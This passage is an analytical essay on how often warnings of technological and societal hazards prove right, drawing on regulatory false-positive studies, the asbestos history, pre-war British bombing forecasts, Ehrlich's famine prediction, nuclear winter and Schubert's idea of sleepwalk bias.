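The other count began with complaints about the *precautionary principle*, the rule that governments should act against a serious possible hazard before there is strong proof of harm. Critics say the principle leads to a great many regulations against dangers that don't exist. Hansen and Tickner set out to check this in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter published by the European Environment Agency. They searched books, articles and websites for examples, interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 alleged cases.

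They accepted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if it met two conditions. First, the authorities had to have suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, such as with a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Ordering more research did not count. Second, later evidence had to give at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. They took this phrase from a scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where it means a confidence of 67 to 95 per cent. They looked first at international reviews, then at national ones, and turned to individual studies only when there was no review.

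| Category | What it means | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | There was a hazard, and people or nature were exposed to it | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Unregulated alarm | People raised an alarm but no authority acted on it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | The critics looked at one harm and left out others | 7 | Nuclear power |
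| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | Authorities acted, and there is high confidence that the suspected risk was absent | 4 | Saccharin |

The best known of the four false positives is the American swine flu programme of 1976. In January twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, and two theories about the timing of epidemics also pointed to a bad winter. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came, but the vaccine seemed to be causing a rare paralysing disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, so officials suspended the programme after about 40 million of 200 million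 Americans had been vaccinated. By mid-December 107 cases of the disease had been reported, including six deaths.

Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was wrong given what people knew at the time, and a rough calculation supports them. The influenza pandemic of 1957 had cost the United States about $7 billion. By Nesse's rule, spending $135 million to prevent a repeat was worthwhile if the chance of one was above about 2 per cent. Lawsuits and other expenses later brought the total to roughly $225 million. At that total, and if the programme had protected only the fifth of the population that was vaccinated, the threshold would have been about 16 per cent, which is still low for a danger that most of the experts took seriously. The better criticism is that there was a more cautious option, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. One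 member of the advisory committee suggested this, but the committee never properly discussed it. Others feared that distributing the stored vaccine would take too long.

In 1977 the United States required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin after studies showed that it gave rats bladder cancer. Most scientists now agree that it doesn't cause bladder cancer in people. Food irradiation uses radiation to kill bacteria and insects in food. American regulators withdrew their approval of irradiated bacon in 1968 after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. They approved no other irradiated foods for many years, although by 1981 the World Health Organization had concluded that such food was safe to eat.

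The fourth case is the southern corn leaf blight, a plant disease. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected the blight to return and destroy much of the harvest. The blight did return, but the department had overestimated the damage, which was far less than the year before, probably because of the weather. Neither the blight nor the influenza virus was a technology, so only two of the four cases are false alarms about a human invention.

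### Why 4 in 88 is not a rate of false alarms

Mazur's result is compatible with Hansen and Tickner's because the two studies measured different things. Mazur took a set of warnings and counted how many were true, while Hansen and Tickner took regulations that somebody had called needless and counted how many of those complaints were justified.

Suppose critics of a dam inspectorate list 88 repairs they consider a waste of money, and a panel agrees that four of them were. The critics have clearly exaggerated, but the panel has not worked out what share of the inspectors' warnings were false. To do that, it would also have to count the repairs nobody complained about, which would probably lower the share, and the warnings that dam owners ignored, some of which may also have been false.

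Hansen and Tickner wanted to know whether precaution leads to too much regulation, so they excluded warnings that regulators did not act on. Their four cases therefore leave out some of the clearest false alarms. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Large studies found no such link, and ten of the twelve authors later withdrew their support for that interpretation. Many British parents had refused the vaccine for their children, but health agencies kept recommending it, so Hansen and Tickner class the case as an unregulated alarm. They class the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer the same way.

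They also conclude that false positives are rare compared with missed dangers. They can't have learned this from the 88 cases, because they did not collect missed dangers in the same way. An earlier version of the work, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), went further and concluded that worries about false positives are not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle. The count does weaken that argument, since the critics had every reason to put forward their best examples. It would be stronger evidence if the researchers had also examined a random sample of precautionary regulations.

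### Who chose the cases and who judged them

Lawless's team meant its 45 cases to be representative but did not pick them by strict rules. It left out ordinary transport accidents, industrial fires and most dangers to people at work. Every case had also reached the news, so the sample could not include a real hazard that a doctor described in a medical journal and everyone else ignored. A reviewer for the magazine *Choice* noted that no study like Mazur's existed for warnings that received little attention and later proved true. Mazur's figure of 58 per cent therefore applies only to warnings that attracted public attention.

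Most of the 88 complaints came from opponents of regulation. For 28 of them, Hansen and Tickner's list cites a single 1998 collection of "unfounded health scares" by Lieberman and Kwon. The people who judged the complaints also had a point of view, since the agency that published the chapter had argued for more precaution in an earlier report.

Mazur also had more hindsight, 30 to 50 years, which is enough for most cancers to appear. Many of the 88 complaints were about scares of the 1980s and 1990s, and the researchers first published their verdicts in 2007. They found little evidence on people who had used a mobile phone for more than ten years, so they left that case open. Some of the other undecided cases, 32 in all, may have been left open only because too little time had passed.

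Others would probably never have been settled, because it is very hard to prove the absence of harm to the standard that Hansen and Tickner set. They note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which classifies substances by how likely they are to cause cancer, had listed only one as probably not carcinogenic to humans. When expert panels disagreed, Hansen and Tickner usually rejected the claim of a false alarm. If all 32 open cases were harmless, there could be 36 false positives instead of 4.

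The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that the "real risk" category was much easier to enter. He objected that the 2007 paper he was criticizing counted some highly uncertain risks as real when nobody had shown any harm. He said the researchers sometimes treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as measurements, for example, and sometimes took a statistical association for proof of a cause. In his view, even a nonexistent risk could count as real under these criteria, which may be why the researchers found so few false alarms.

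The two studies share enough cases to show that the verdict on a warning depends a lot on who is judging. Hansen and Tickner cite Mazur for seven of the alleged false positives on their list, but they accepted none of the seven as false. They classed mercury in fish and the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate as real risks, and two other cases as unregulated alarms. They listed the cranberry scare of 1959 as undecided, while Anderson calls it false in his review.

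In the dispute over acid rain, both those who warned of harm and those who doubted it were partly right. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1995 that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or human health. A US government assessment published the next year found that most forest ecosystems showed no known damage, but that acid rain had harmed some very sensitive ones, especially spruce and fir forests high in the eastern mountains. Hansen and Tickner therefore call it a real risk. Because that category ignores the size of the harm, it would include a mistaken warning that forests were dying all over the country as well as an accurate one about sick trees on mountaintops.

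### Asbestos from the first warning to the ban

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects fourteen histories of missed dangers. They include radiation, with injuries first reported in 1896, and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, with a warning in 1974. In all fourteen, people at first thought something harmful was safe. The editors invited industry representatives to supply false alarms for comparison, but no suitable example emerged. The agency acknowledges that most of the contributors had been active in the events they describe. The collection is good evidence of how societies can miss a danger, but it can't show how often they do, because the editors chose the cases to illustrate such failures.

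Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* covers the history with the longest list of warnings. Large-scale mining of asbestos, a fibrous mineral that doesn't burn, began in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of the first women to inspect British factories, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles like glass.

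A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with diseased lungs. The man told him that ten people had worked in his room when he started and that the other nine were dead. Murray repeated this to a government inquiry in 1906 but added that factories were now doing more to control dust. Nobody checked the story of the nine deaths, and the inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. British officials looked into the matter in 1912 and 1917 but found too little evidence to act. By 1918, however, insurance companies in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

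In the late 1920s, after doctors had described several deaths in medical journals, the government ordered a study. Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, examined 363 workers and found asbestosis, or scarring of the lungs, in a quarter of them. It affected 66 per cent of those with at least twenty years in the job and none of those with less than four. The government responded quickly, and in 1931 it introduced the world's first regulations to control asbestos dust. But inspectors brought only two prosecutions under the regulations in 37 years, and the rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, leaving out the builders and insulation workers who used the product.

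By then asbestos was also causing cancer, which Deane had not foreseen. Reports of lung cancer in asbestos workers appeared from the 1930s. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that men who had worked in a Rochdale asbestos factory for twenty years or more had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. He published the result although the company's directors tried to stop him. In 1960 doctors in South Africa reported 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare and deadly cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Of these patients, 45 had been exposed to asbestos, some only by playing on waste heaps as children. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused the disease, but Britain and the European Union did not ban all forms of asbestos until 1998–99.

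Gee and Greenberg attribute part of the delay to the 10 to 40 years the diseases take to develop. When a study showed that the dust of the 1930s caused cancer in the 1950s, the factories could reply that they had since become cleaner. Nobody could test whether the cleaner conditions were safe for another twenty years, and by then the factories had become cleaner again. Healthy survivors also made the danger look smaller. When Gee visited asbestos plants in the 1980s as a trade union adviser, workers pointed to the fit old men who came to the annual pensioners' party, overlooking those who had died. Deane had warned of this mistake in 1898.

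The historian Peter Bartrip, in *Too little, too late?* (1998), thinks that hindsight makes the warning of 1898 look clearer than it was. Asbestos was one of four dusty trades in that year's report, and the following year it got fewer than six lines out of 536 pages. An 891-page book on dangerous trades from 1902 mentions it once. The industry was small, with 3,762 workers in Britain as late as 1921, and doctors easily confused asbestosis with tuberculosis. Bartrip finds no compelling medical evidence before the late 1920s, and he thinks the government acted quickly once it had some.

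Bartrip is persuasive about what an official could have concluded from those reports. An inspector's few lines were enough to identify a kind of harm but not to estimate how many people would suffer it. They were still good reason to find out, and an official in 1906 could have checked Murray's story of the nine dead workers. Bartrip's defence also does not cover the decades after 1931, when the government had its evidence but hardly enforced its own rules.

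Most of the damage that earlier action could have prevented was done in those decades. Asbestos imports into Europe peaked in the 1970s, and in 2001 Gee and Greenberg expected 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over the following 35 years. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that the Dutch would have had 34,000 fewer victims, out of an expected 52,600, if they had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993. Asbestos did have real benefits in brake linings and fire protection. In 1967 *The Lancet*, a medical journal, argued with little evidence that it could save more lives than it could possibly endanger. Substitutes for most uses were available by the 1970s.

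### Were the doomsayers wrong about looms and coffee?

Economic historians tend to give a more cheerful account. In *Historical predictions that technology would bring calamity have largely failed*, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth point out that technology has caused anxiety throughout history, even though economists widely consider it the main source of economic progress. Their title's claim is hard to dispute for society as a whole, since most people in industrial countries live longer and are far richer than their ancestors were when the first steam engines appeared.

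The blogger algon33 drew the opposite conclusion in "The Doomers Were Right" (October 2025). Replying to people who compare fears of AI with old fears of coffee, algon33 argues that many of the warnings people now laugh at came true. Weavers said machines would take their work, and the machines did. Socrates said writing would weaken memory, and educated people no longer recite long epic poems by heart. Some people feared coffee shops would destroy the social order, and the shops did become meeting places for revolutionaries.

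The essay and the historians disagree less than their titles suggest. A weaver who foresaw losing his living to the power loom was right, but he was wrong if he also expected the whole country to become poorer. algon33 concedes that many of the other dangers never appeared, that the benefits were larger than the critics expected, and that the inventions were worthwhile overall. The essay adds that the warnings were often vague. People said that coffee shops would destroy society, when it would have been more modest and more accurate to say that rebels would meet there. Whether a correct warning describes a disaster can also depend on what people value. Socrates might have mourned the loss of memorised epics, for example, though few readers today do.

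The main objection is that algon33 picked warnings that are well known partly because something did happen. Some of the successes are also doubtful. For example, algon33 asserts without evidence that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. A critic can list just as many warnings that failed, such as the many dates preachers have set for the end of the world, but a list of only failures is also selective. Mazur's 31 cases, for all their faults, are therefore better evidence than either list.

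Wildavsky's case is better than a list of anecdotes because he argued from the scientific evidence about each scare. Hansen and Tickner cite him for seven of their 88 cases, including acid rain, global warming and the pesticide DDT, and class five of the seven as real risks. Given Cox's doubts about that category, this does not refute Wildavsky on every point, but global warming is a bad example to use as evidence that environmental warnings are usually false. Wildavsky and other critics also argued that precaution holds back useful inventions. Hansen and Tickner reply that the warning about saccharin encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners. That is a fair point where substitutes are possible, but it is weaker for irradiation, because regulators held back a safe method of killing bacteria in food.

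Needless regulation also occurred outside these 88 cases. Issues in Science and Technology's *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* reviews a book by Kabat, who criticises American states for banning some products that contain bisphenol A, a chemical used in food containers and receipts. The US Food and Drug Administration had concluded that the amounts in food were safe. Hansen and Tickner, however, say that scientists disagree about the chemical.

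### Health hazards and the end of civilisation

On this evidence, a warning about technology that reaches the public is roughly as likely to be right as wrong about the existence of a danger. Mazur's figure of 58 per cent comes almost entirely from hazards to health and the environment, such as drugs, food additives and pollution. The exceptions, such as nuclear power and the ozone layer, are too few to support a separate rate. The figure therefore has little bearing on the chance that a new technology will destroy civilisation. It also does not account for how bad the true dangers were, or for disasters that people prevented because they believed the warning.

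Health hazards also produce evidence while there is still time to act on it. Merewether could examine 363 asbestos workers, compare those who had worked for four years with those who had worked for twenty, and tell the government what the dust did to people. Society survived the harm and could learn from it. Someone who warns of a war or a machine that could end civilisation has no early victims to examine, and may have to persuade a government before such a disaster has ever happened.

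## How close were imagined worst cases to what happened?

Mazur counted a warning as true if the danger was real, but a forecast can be right about the kind of harm and badly wrong about its size or timing. The bombing of British cities is a good case for judging the three separately, because officials wrote down figures for an air war before 1939, and these can be compared with the German raids that followed. The officials also had some casualties from the First World War raids to study.

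### How officials arrived at their casualty figures

German aircraft dropped about 300 tons of bombs on the British Isles in the First World War, killing 1,413 people and injuring 3,407, or 16 casualties per ton. In London the rate was 52 per ton in the sixteen night raids of 1917–18 and 121 in the two day raids. Richard Titmuss traces these figures through the government's files in *The Expected Attack*, the first chapter of his official history *Problems of Social Policy* (1950). In 1924 the Air Staff, the planners of the Royal Air Force (RAF), decided to allow for 50 casualties per ton in crowded areas, a third of them deaths.

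British estimates of the tonnage of bombs an enemy would drop each day kept rising. In 1922 Lord Balfour, a former prime minister, wrote of 75 tons a day falling on London. The Air Staff's figure was 150 tons in 1934 and 644 in 1937. For the 1937 figure, they estimated that Germany would have 1,710 bombers by 1939, able to drop 2,250 tons a day, then subtracted a third for attacks on France and more for bad weather, British defences and forced landings. They added that the Germans, with their love of the "Kolossal", might try to drop 3,500 tons in the first 24 hours, although this was more than they thought the whole bomber force could drop in a day. In March 1939 the Air Ministry told health officials to expect an average of 700 tons a day for the first fortnight.

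In March 1938, 42 tons of bombs reportedly caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona, including 1,000 deaths. Britain's Air Raid Precautions Department, which planned civil defence, therefore raised its estimate from 50 casualties per ton of bombs to 72. It had no figures for how badly survivors were hurt, so it assumed that half would be seriously injured and half slightly, as Titmuss explains in *The Expected Consequences*. It expected each ton to kill 24 people, seriously injure 24 and slightly injure 24.

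The historian Brett Holman combined the highest of these assumptions in Airminded's *The expected holocaust*. He took 3,500 tons on the first day, 700 tons on each of the next 59 days, and 48 people killed or seriously injured per ton. At that rate, the total of 44,800 tons would kill or seriously injure about 2.15 million people in two months, 168,000 of them on the first day.

No committee produced this exact figure, and Holman concedes that 700 tons a day may be too much for 60 days. But the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British war planning, came close to it in 1937, when it assumed that 60 days of bombing might kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. At 50 casualties per ton, that many casualties would take 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day.

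### Which assumption was wrong?

Over the whole war, German attacks killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain, seriously injured 86,000 and slightly injured 149,000, according to a later chapter by Titmuss, *Arithmetic of Stress*. The dead and seriously injured come to 7 per cent of Holman's 2.15 million. The dead alone are a tenth of the committee's 600,000, and they died over more than five years instead of 60 days.

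The total weight of bombs does not explain the difference. The Germans dropped about 71,000 tons on the United Kingdom, well above 44,800, but spread them over the whole country and the whole war. About 8,200 tons fell on London by the end of 1941. Even if all of that fell during the eight months of heavy raids that began in September 1940, the average would be about 34 tons a day, a twentieth of the Air Ministry's figure.

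Titmuss thinks the main mistake was the assumed number of casualties per ton of bombs. In night raids on large cities, a ton of high explosive killed four or five people and injured ten to fifteen, most of them slightly. At the assumed rate of 24 deaths per ton, 44,800 tons would have killed 1,075,000 people. At the actual rate, the same bombs would have killed about 200,000, or about four-fifths fewer. Casualties also depended on population density. A ton caused about three casualties in parts of London with fewer than five people per acre, and about 20 in parts with more than forty.

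The real rate was low partly because people had shelters, many had left the cities, and Britain had a year to prepare. Holman thinks a sudden mass attack in September 1939 could have been much worse than the Blitz, although Germany did not have the forces for it.

The planners had a more accurate figure available. The First World War rate for the whole country was 16 casualties per ton, within the range of 15 to 20 that large cities suffered in 1940–41. The planners reasonably preferred London's higher rate because London was the likely target and its people lived close together. But that rate came from eighteen raids by about 128 aeroplanes, and the Barcelona rate came from only 42 tons of bombs, so one or two unusually deadly raids could raise the average a great deal.

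Few people could correct the number. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the 50 had come from, but they kept multiplying by it. The government had refused to pay for research into what high explosive does to a city. The RAF also had an interest in a high figure, because it had to justify its existence as a separate service. *Rhetoric and Reality in Air Warfare* (Biddle, 2002) finds that British and American airmen mostly discounted evidence from the Spanish Civil War that did not fit their beliefs, arguing that the war was not between major powers. They were also mistaken about how accurately they could bomb. In 1941 a British review found that on any given night only about one crew in five dropped its bombs within five miles of the target.

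Better research did not immediately make forecasts accurate. In June 1940 the scientists J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood used new data on bombs to forecast what 500 bombers would do to a typical English town, and they happened to choose Coventry. After the great raid on Coventry that November, an official book reported that the results had exactly confirmed their forecast of damage and casualties. But Titmuss points out that only 330 bombers took part and that they dropped half as many bombs as the scientists had assumed. If the totals did match, each bomb did about twice as much harm as Bernal and Garwood had calculated.

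### Gas, panic and lost homes

The forecasters were right that bombers would attack cities and kill civilians in large numbers. Landau-Taylor, who is sceptical of most such forecasts, credits them with this in Palladium, though he thinks they greatly overestimated what bombing would achieve. They also expected harms that never came. In 1938 the Air Raid Precautions Department assumed in its planning that a quarter of the tonnage dropped would be poison gas, and the government later issued gas masks to the whole population, but Germany never dropped gas on Britain.

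Officials were just as worried about panic. The head of the London police asked for about 17,000 soldiers to control people fleeing the city and prevent crushes at stations. In 1938, a committee of eminent psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, or three to four million cases in six months according to official estimates. A review of Titmuss's history in The Spectator (1950) reported that psychiatrists' consulting rooms were deserted when the bombs fell. The most common complaint was bed-wetting among evacuated children.

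The planners largely overlooked homelessness, a less dramatic harm. On average, each ton of high explosive that fell on a built-up area damaged 115 houses, ten of them beyond repair. For every civilian killed, 35 lost their homes, temporarily or permanently. By June 1941 about 2.25 million people had become homeless. An official committee had predicted that at least 500,000 houses would be destroyed or fit only for demolition in the first year. The actual number was 222,000 in the whole war, though each ton did more damage than the committee had expected. The committee was concerned with compensation for property, and few people considered where the families would sleep.

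Some people doubted the worst stories at the time. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane wanted much better protection against air raids, but in *ARP* (1938) he also rejected the claim that a single raid could wipe out London. Britain's experience also understates how bad bombing can be. Clapson (2019), in *The Blitz Companion*, notes that people in other countries suffered far more from it than the British did. In March 1945 American bombers killed roughly 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night. British planners had imagined destruction on something like that scale, but in Britain and about six years earlier.

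### Hospital beds and the Munich crisis

The mistaken forecast affected hospital planning before any bombs fell. The official casualty rates implied a need for between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds, depending on how long each patient stayed. In *Preparations*, Titmuss writes that officials in the Ministry of Health's new hospital division disbelieved these numbers and asked whether a country with so many casualties could carry on a war at all. But they didn't feel competent to argue with the Air Ministry, so they kept their doubts to themselves. In April 1939 a Cabinet committee settled on 300,000 beds, the most it thought the country could provide.

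Before the Second World War, British officials feared that over 400,000 air-raid casualties might be in hospital after four weeks of bombing. When war broke out, hospitals emptied about 140,000 beds for casualties who did not arrive. The sick, the old and expectant mothers suffered because hospitals sent them home or turned them away, as Titmuss recounts in *Hospitals in Transition*. In September 1940, the worst month of continuous bombing, the number of air-raid casualties in hospital never rose above 7,380, according to *Hospitals in Demand*. During the following six months, hospitals always had at least 70,000 empty casualty beds.

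Some of this effort was useful in other ways. To prepare for the expected casualties, the government had to bring charitable and municipal hospitals into one scheme, which was Britain's first attempt at a national hospital service. It installed nearly 1,000 operating theatres and began storing blood for transfusions. The army later used many of the beds. By Nesse's reasoning, keeping beds empty may be justified as protection against a disaster, but that judgment has to take into account the patients who lost their places.

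The forecast may also have affected foreign policy. In September 1938 Britain and France agreed at Munich that Germany could take part of Czechoslovakia. Biddle quotes a 1941 letter in which Winston Churchill, by then prime minister, complained to the head of the RAF that the Air Staff's picture of destruction had been greatly exaggerated and had "played a definite part in the desertion of Czecho-Slovakia". Churchill did not mention that he had added to the alarm himself in 1934, when he told Parliament that continuous bombing would drive at least three or four million people out of London.

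Many people in Britain feared bombing in 1938. In an unofficial national ballot a few years earlier, about 9.6 million people had voted to abolish all military aircraft (Holman, 2020, *Spectre and spectacle*). History Today's *The Spectre of the Bomber* treats terror of bombing as one of the key influences on the policy of giving way to Germany. Britain was also still rearming and few people wanted another war, and historians disagree about the policy as a whole. The 1938 crisis also led the government to speed up civil defence (The National Archives, *Civil defence measures*). An exaggerated forecast can therefore encourage people both to prepare for a danger and to make concessions they would otherwise refuse.

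### The war that was supposed to be short

Before 1914, people usually erred by imagining too little harm. Prussia had beaten Austria in seven weeks in 1866 and the main French armies in little more than a month in 1870. Anyone who judged by these wars could reasonably expect the next one to be short. The American Civil War, which lasted four years and ended with long sieges fought from trenches, would have been a better guide, but many European officers thought they had little to learn from it.

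Ivan Bloch based his forecast on new weapons. Rifles now fired quickly and accurately over long distances, and smokeless powder hid the men who fired them. Attackers would have to cross open ground under this fire, while defenders could shoot from trenches. Bloch concluded that both armies would dig in, that frontal attacks would fail with enormous losses, and that neither side could win quickly. The war would become a contest of endurance, decided by hunger, bankruptcy and revolution at home.

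This describes the Western Front well, where the line hardly moved between the end of 1914 and the spring of 1918. About nine million soldiers died in the war as a whole. Food shortages helped bring down the Russian government in 1917 and weakened Germany and Austria-Hungary the year after. Bloch's prediction was less accurate for the Eastern Front, where armies still advanced hundreds of miles. He also thought the economies of industrial states would soon give way, but governments borrowed, rationed food and put millions of new workers into factories, and the war lasted more than four years.

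Bloch's book was among the best warnings of its time about what would happen if governments fought. His claim that a great war had become impossible was wrong because it depended on how statesmen would behave, which he understood far less well than rifles and railways.

### Famine in the 1970s

In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich argued in *The Population Bomb* that the population was growing faster than the food supply, and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He said that no emergency programme begun at that point could prevent this, so he can't claim that the famine failed to come because people listened to him.

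Ehrlich had good reason to take famine seriously. Less than ten years earlier, tens of millions of people had starved in China, though mainly because of government policies, not a lack of land. In the 1970s famines killed people in Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Cambodia, and war, bad government and poverty were again major causes. Famine probably killed a few million people over the decade, a small fraction of what Ehrlich predicted.

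His main mistake was underestimating how quickly the food supply could grow. Farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting new high-yield varieties of wheat when the book appeared, and their harvests rose sharply. The world's population has grown from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to more than 8 billion, yet food production per person has increased. Ehrlich later became one of the chief organisers of the campaign to publicise nuclear winter, as Landau-Taylor notes in Palladium. His record on famine is a reason to check the nuclear winter theory carefully, but it can't show whether the theory is true.

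### Nuclear winter

In 1983 a group of American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, argued that the smoke from a nuclear war could be deadlier than the explosions. Burning cities would send soot high into the air, where sunlight would heat it and make it rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes smoke away. There it could block sunlight for years, cooling the ground and ruining harvests even in countries that had not been bombed.

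The size of the effect depends on how many cities burn, how much fuel each contains, how much of the fuel turns to soot, and how much of the soot reaches the stratosphere. Researchers estimate the total by multiplying these four quantities, as British planners multiplied tons of bombs by casualties per ton. If each quantity were off by a factor of two, all in the same direction, the estimate would be too high or too low by a factor of sixteen.

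Landau-Taylor thinks the evidence has gone against the models. He points out that smoke from the huge oil-well fires of the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as predicted. Sagan had warned that those fires might disrupt harvests in Asia, but they didn't. Smoke from Canadian wildfires did reach the stratosphere in 2017, but it disappeared faster than the models implied. Landau-Taylor also says that many of the scientists behind the theory were activists who wanted to frighten world leaders out of using nuclear weapons. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a burning city and found that far less soot reached the stratosphere than earlier studies had assumed.

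Climate modellers interpret the same fires differently. They argue that the smoke in Kuwait stayed low because scattered oil wells don't produce the single, very hot firestorm that a burning city might. They think the Canadian smoke supports the most important step of the theory. It entered the stratosphere at about 12 kilometres and rose to 23 within two months because sunlight heated the soot in it. Satellites could still detect it after eight months. They think it faded early because most of it was organic matter, which breaks down in sunlight, whereas smoke from cities would contain much more soot. They also object that the Los Alamos simulation gave the fire too little fuel.

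On this side of the dispute, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could starve more than two billion people to death, and one between the United States and Russia more than five billion. These estimates depend on the assumed amount of soot, which the critics dispute.

Both sides have evidence about parts of the process, but nobody has observed the whole process. The cities that burned in 1945 burned before satellites could track their smoke, and modern cities contain different fuel. The critics have shown that some early claims were too confident, but they have not shown that a large nuclear war would leave harvests unharmed. The modellers' political aims don't settle the question. The RAF had an interest in exaggerating the power of bombing, but its casualty figures were wrong because of how it calculated them.

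### Errors in both directions

The table gives each forecast a separate verdict for kind, size and timing.

| Forecast | Kind of harm | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| British air-raid estimates, 1937–39 | Right about bombing, wrong about gas and mass panic | Deaths about ten times too high, homelessness too low | A year too early and much too fast |
| Bloch on a great war, 1898 | Largely right | Roughly right | No date, but he expected economies to give way sooner |
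| The common view before 1914 | Wrong about how armies would fight | Far too low | Far too short |
| Ehrlich on famine, 1968 | Famines came, but not a worldwide one | Far too high | Wrong |
| Nuclear winter, since 1983 | Untested | Untested | Untested |

Four tested forecasts are too few to give a success rate, and they are on the list because they are famous. But they suggest why the kind of harm is easier to predict than the number of deaths. Bloch could work out from a rifle's range that soldiers would dig trenches, and anyone who had seen a bomber could imagine one over London. To estimate deaths, a forecaster also has to know how often each event will happen and how people will respond, and a mistake about either carries through to the total.

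The errors also went both ways, so a simple discount can't correct for them. Dividing every frightening estimate by ten would have come very close to the number of British civilians killed by bombing. But dividing Bloch's estimate by ten in 1900 would have predicted a war less than half as deadly for soldiers as the one Napoleon had fought a century before.

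## What do averted disasters show about the warnings?

German bombs killed far fewer people in Britain than officials had forecast, partly because many people had shelters or had left the cities. The forecast was wrong partly because people believed it and prepared. When a feared disaster doesn't happen at all, it is even harder to tell whether the danger was real.

Suppose an inspector thinks a dam has a 50 per cent chance of bursting if its owner does nothing and a 5 per cent chance if the owner repairs it, while a sceptic is certain it will hold either way. If the owner does nothing and the dam holds, the outcome favours the sceptic by a factor of 2, because the sceptic gave it a 100 per cent chance and the inspector gave it 50. If the owner repairs the dam and it holds, the factor is only about 1.05 (100 per cent against 95), so the outcome is almost no evidence about who was right.

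To learn more, the town needs other evidence, such as deep cracks the builders found during the repair, or the fate of similar dams that nobody repaired. Without such evidence, people can easily mistake a warning that worked for a false alarm. Some of the 88 alleged false alarms, for example, were about real risks that regulators had acted on.

### Sleepwalk bias

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), the philosopher Stefan Schubert argues that people who predict disasters often underestimate how much others will do to prevent them. He calls this error *sleepwalk bias* because they imagine society sleepwalking into the danger. His examples include Karl Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a bloody revolution, and predictions that the world would run out of resources.

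Schubert proposes two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. Paul Ehrlich's famine forecast fits this description. The other is that people do not clearly separate predictions from warnings, so listeners may mistake a sound warning for an overly gloomy prediction.

Some speakers may have a reason to blur the difference between saying what would happen without action and predicting what will happen. As Schubert points out, everyone knows that some action will follow a warning, so a statement about what would happen without any may not move anyone. A flat prediction of disaster is more alarming, and people who believe it may act to prevent the disaster, which would make the prediction false. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay in the newsletter Unfolding Atlas, uses this idea to explain why climate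 scientists often sound more cautious in their papers than in the popular media. They may fear that a forecast which allowed for new climate policies would weaken support for those policies. This is plausible, but the essay offers no data on it.

Schubert thinks the bias is a reason to worry somewhat less about *existential risks*, which are risks of human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. But he says people who study these risks may have overcome the bias, or even overcorrected for it. He also warns against relaxing, because an optimistic prediction can defeat itself too. If everyone expects somebody else to repair the dam, it may never get repaired.

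Readers of his post replied with examples of disasters that people did not avert. Diplomats had more than a month during the crisis of 1914 and still failed to stop the war. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 before it had finished fighting Britain. The crew of the *Titanic* had over two and a half hours to load the lifeboats but left many partly empty. Before the financial crisis of 2008, traders took risks believing that the authorities knew how to prevent a crash.

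Schubert answered that he had never denied that such disasters happen. He claims only that people expect them more often than they occur, and a list of disasters does not refute that. A case counts against him only if someone in it wrongly expected others to act. The traders of 2008 seem to qualify, as does Ivan Bloch, who trusted governments to avoid a great war. Another reader suggested collecting a representative sample of warnings and checking what followed. Until someone does this, nobody can say whether people more often expect too much action from others or too little.

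The cartoonist Scott Adams has made the stronger claim that humanity always avoids slow-moving disasters it can see coming. Schubert did not endorse it, and the long delay in acting on asbestos is a clear counterexample.

Schubert later listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. A disaster may arrive too fast for anyone to react, or be hard to observe until it happens. Voters may see it coming but care more about immediate problems. Countries may be in conflict, or each may leave the work to the others. The technical problem may be harder than people first thought. The harm from asbestos was hard to observe because the diseases took decades to develop. Schubert suspects that people don't distinguish enough between such cases and easier ones. If so, they are too gloomy about the easy cases and too hopeful about the hard ones.

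### How a warning of 50 per cent fits a prediction below 10

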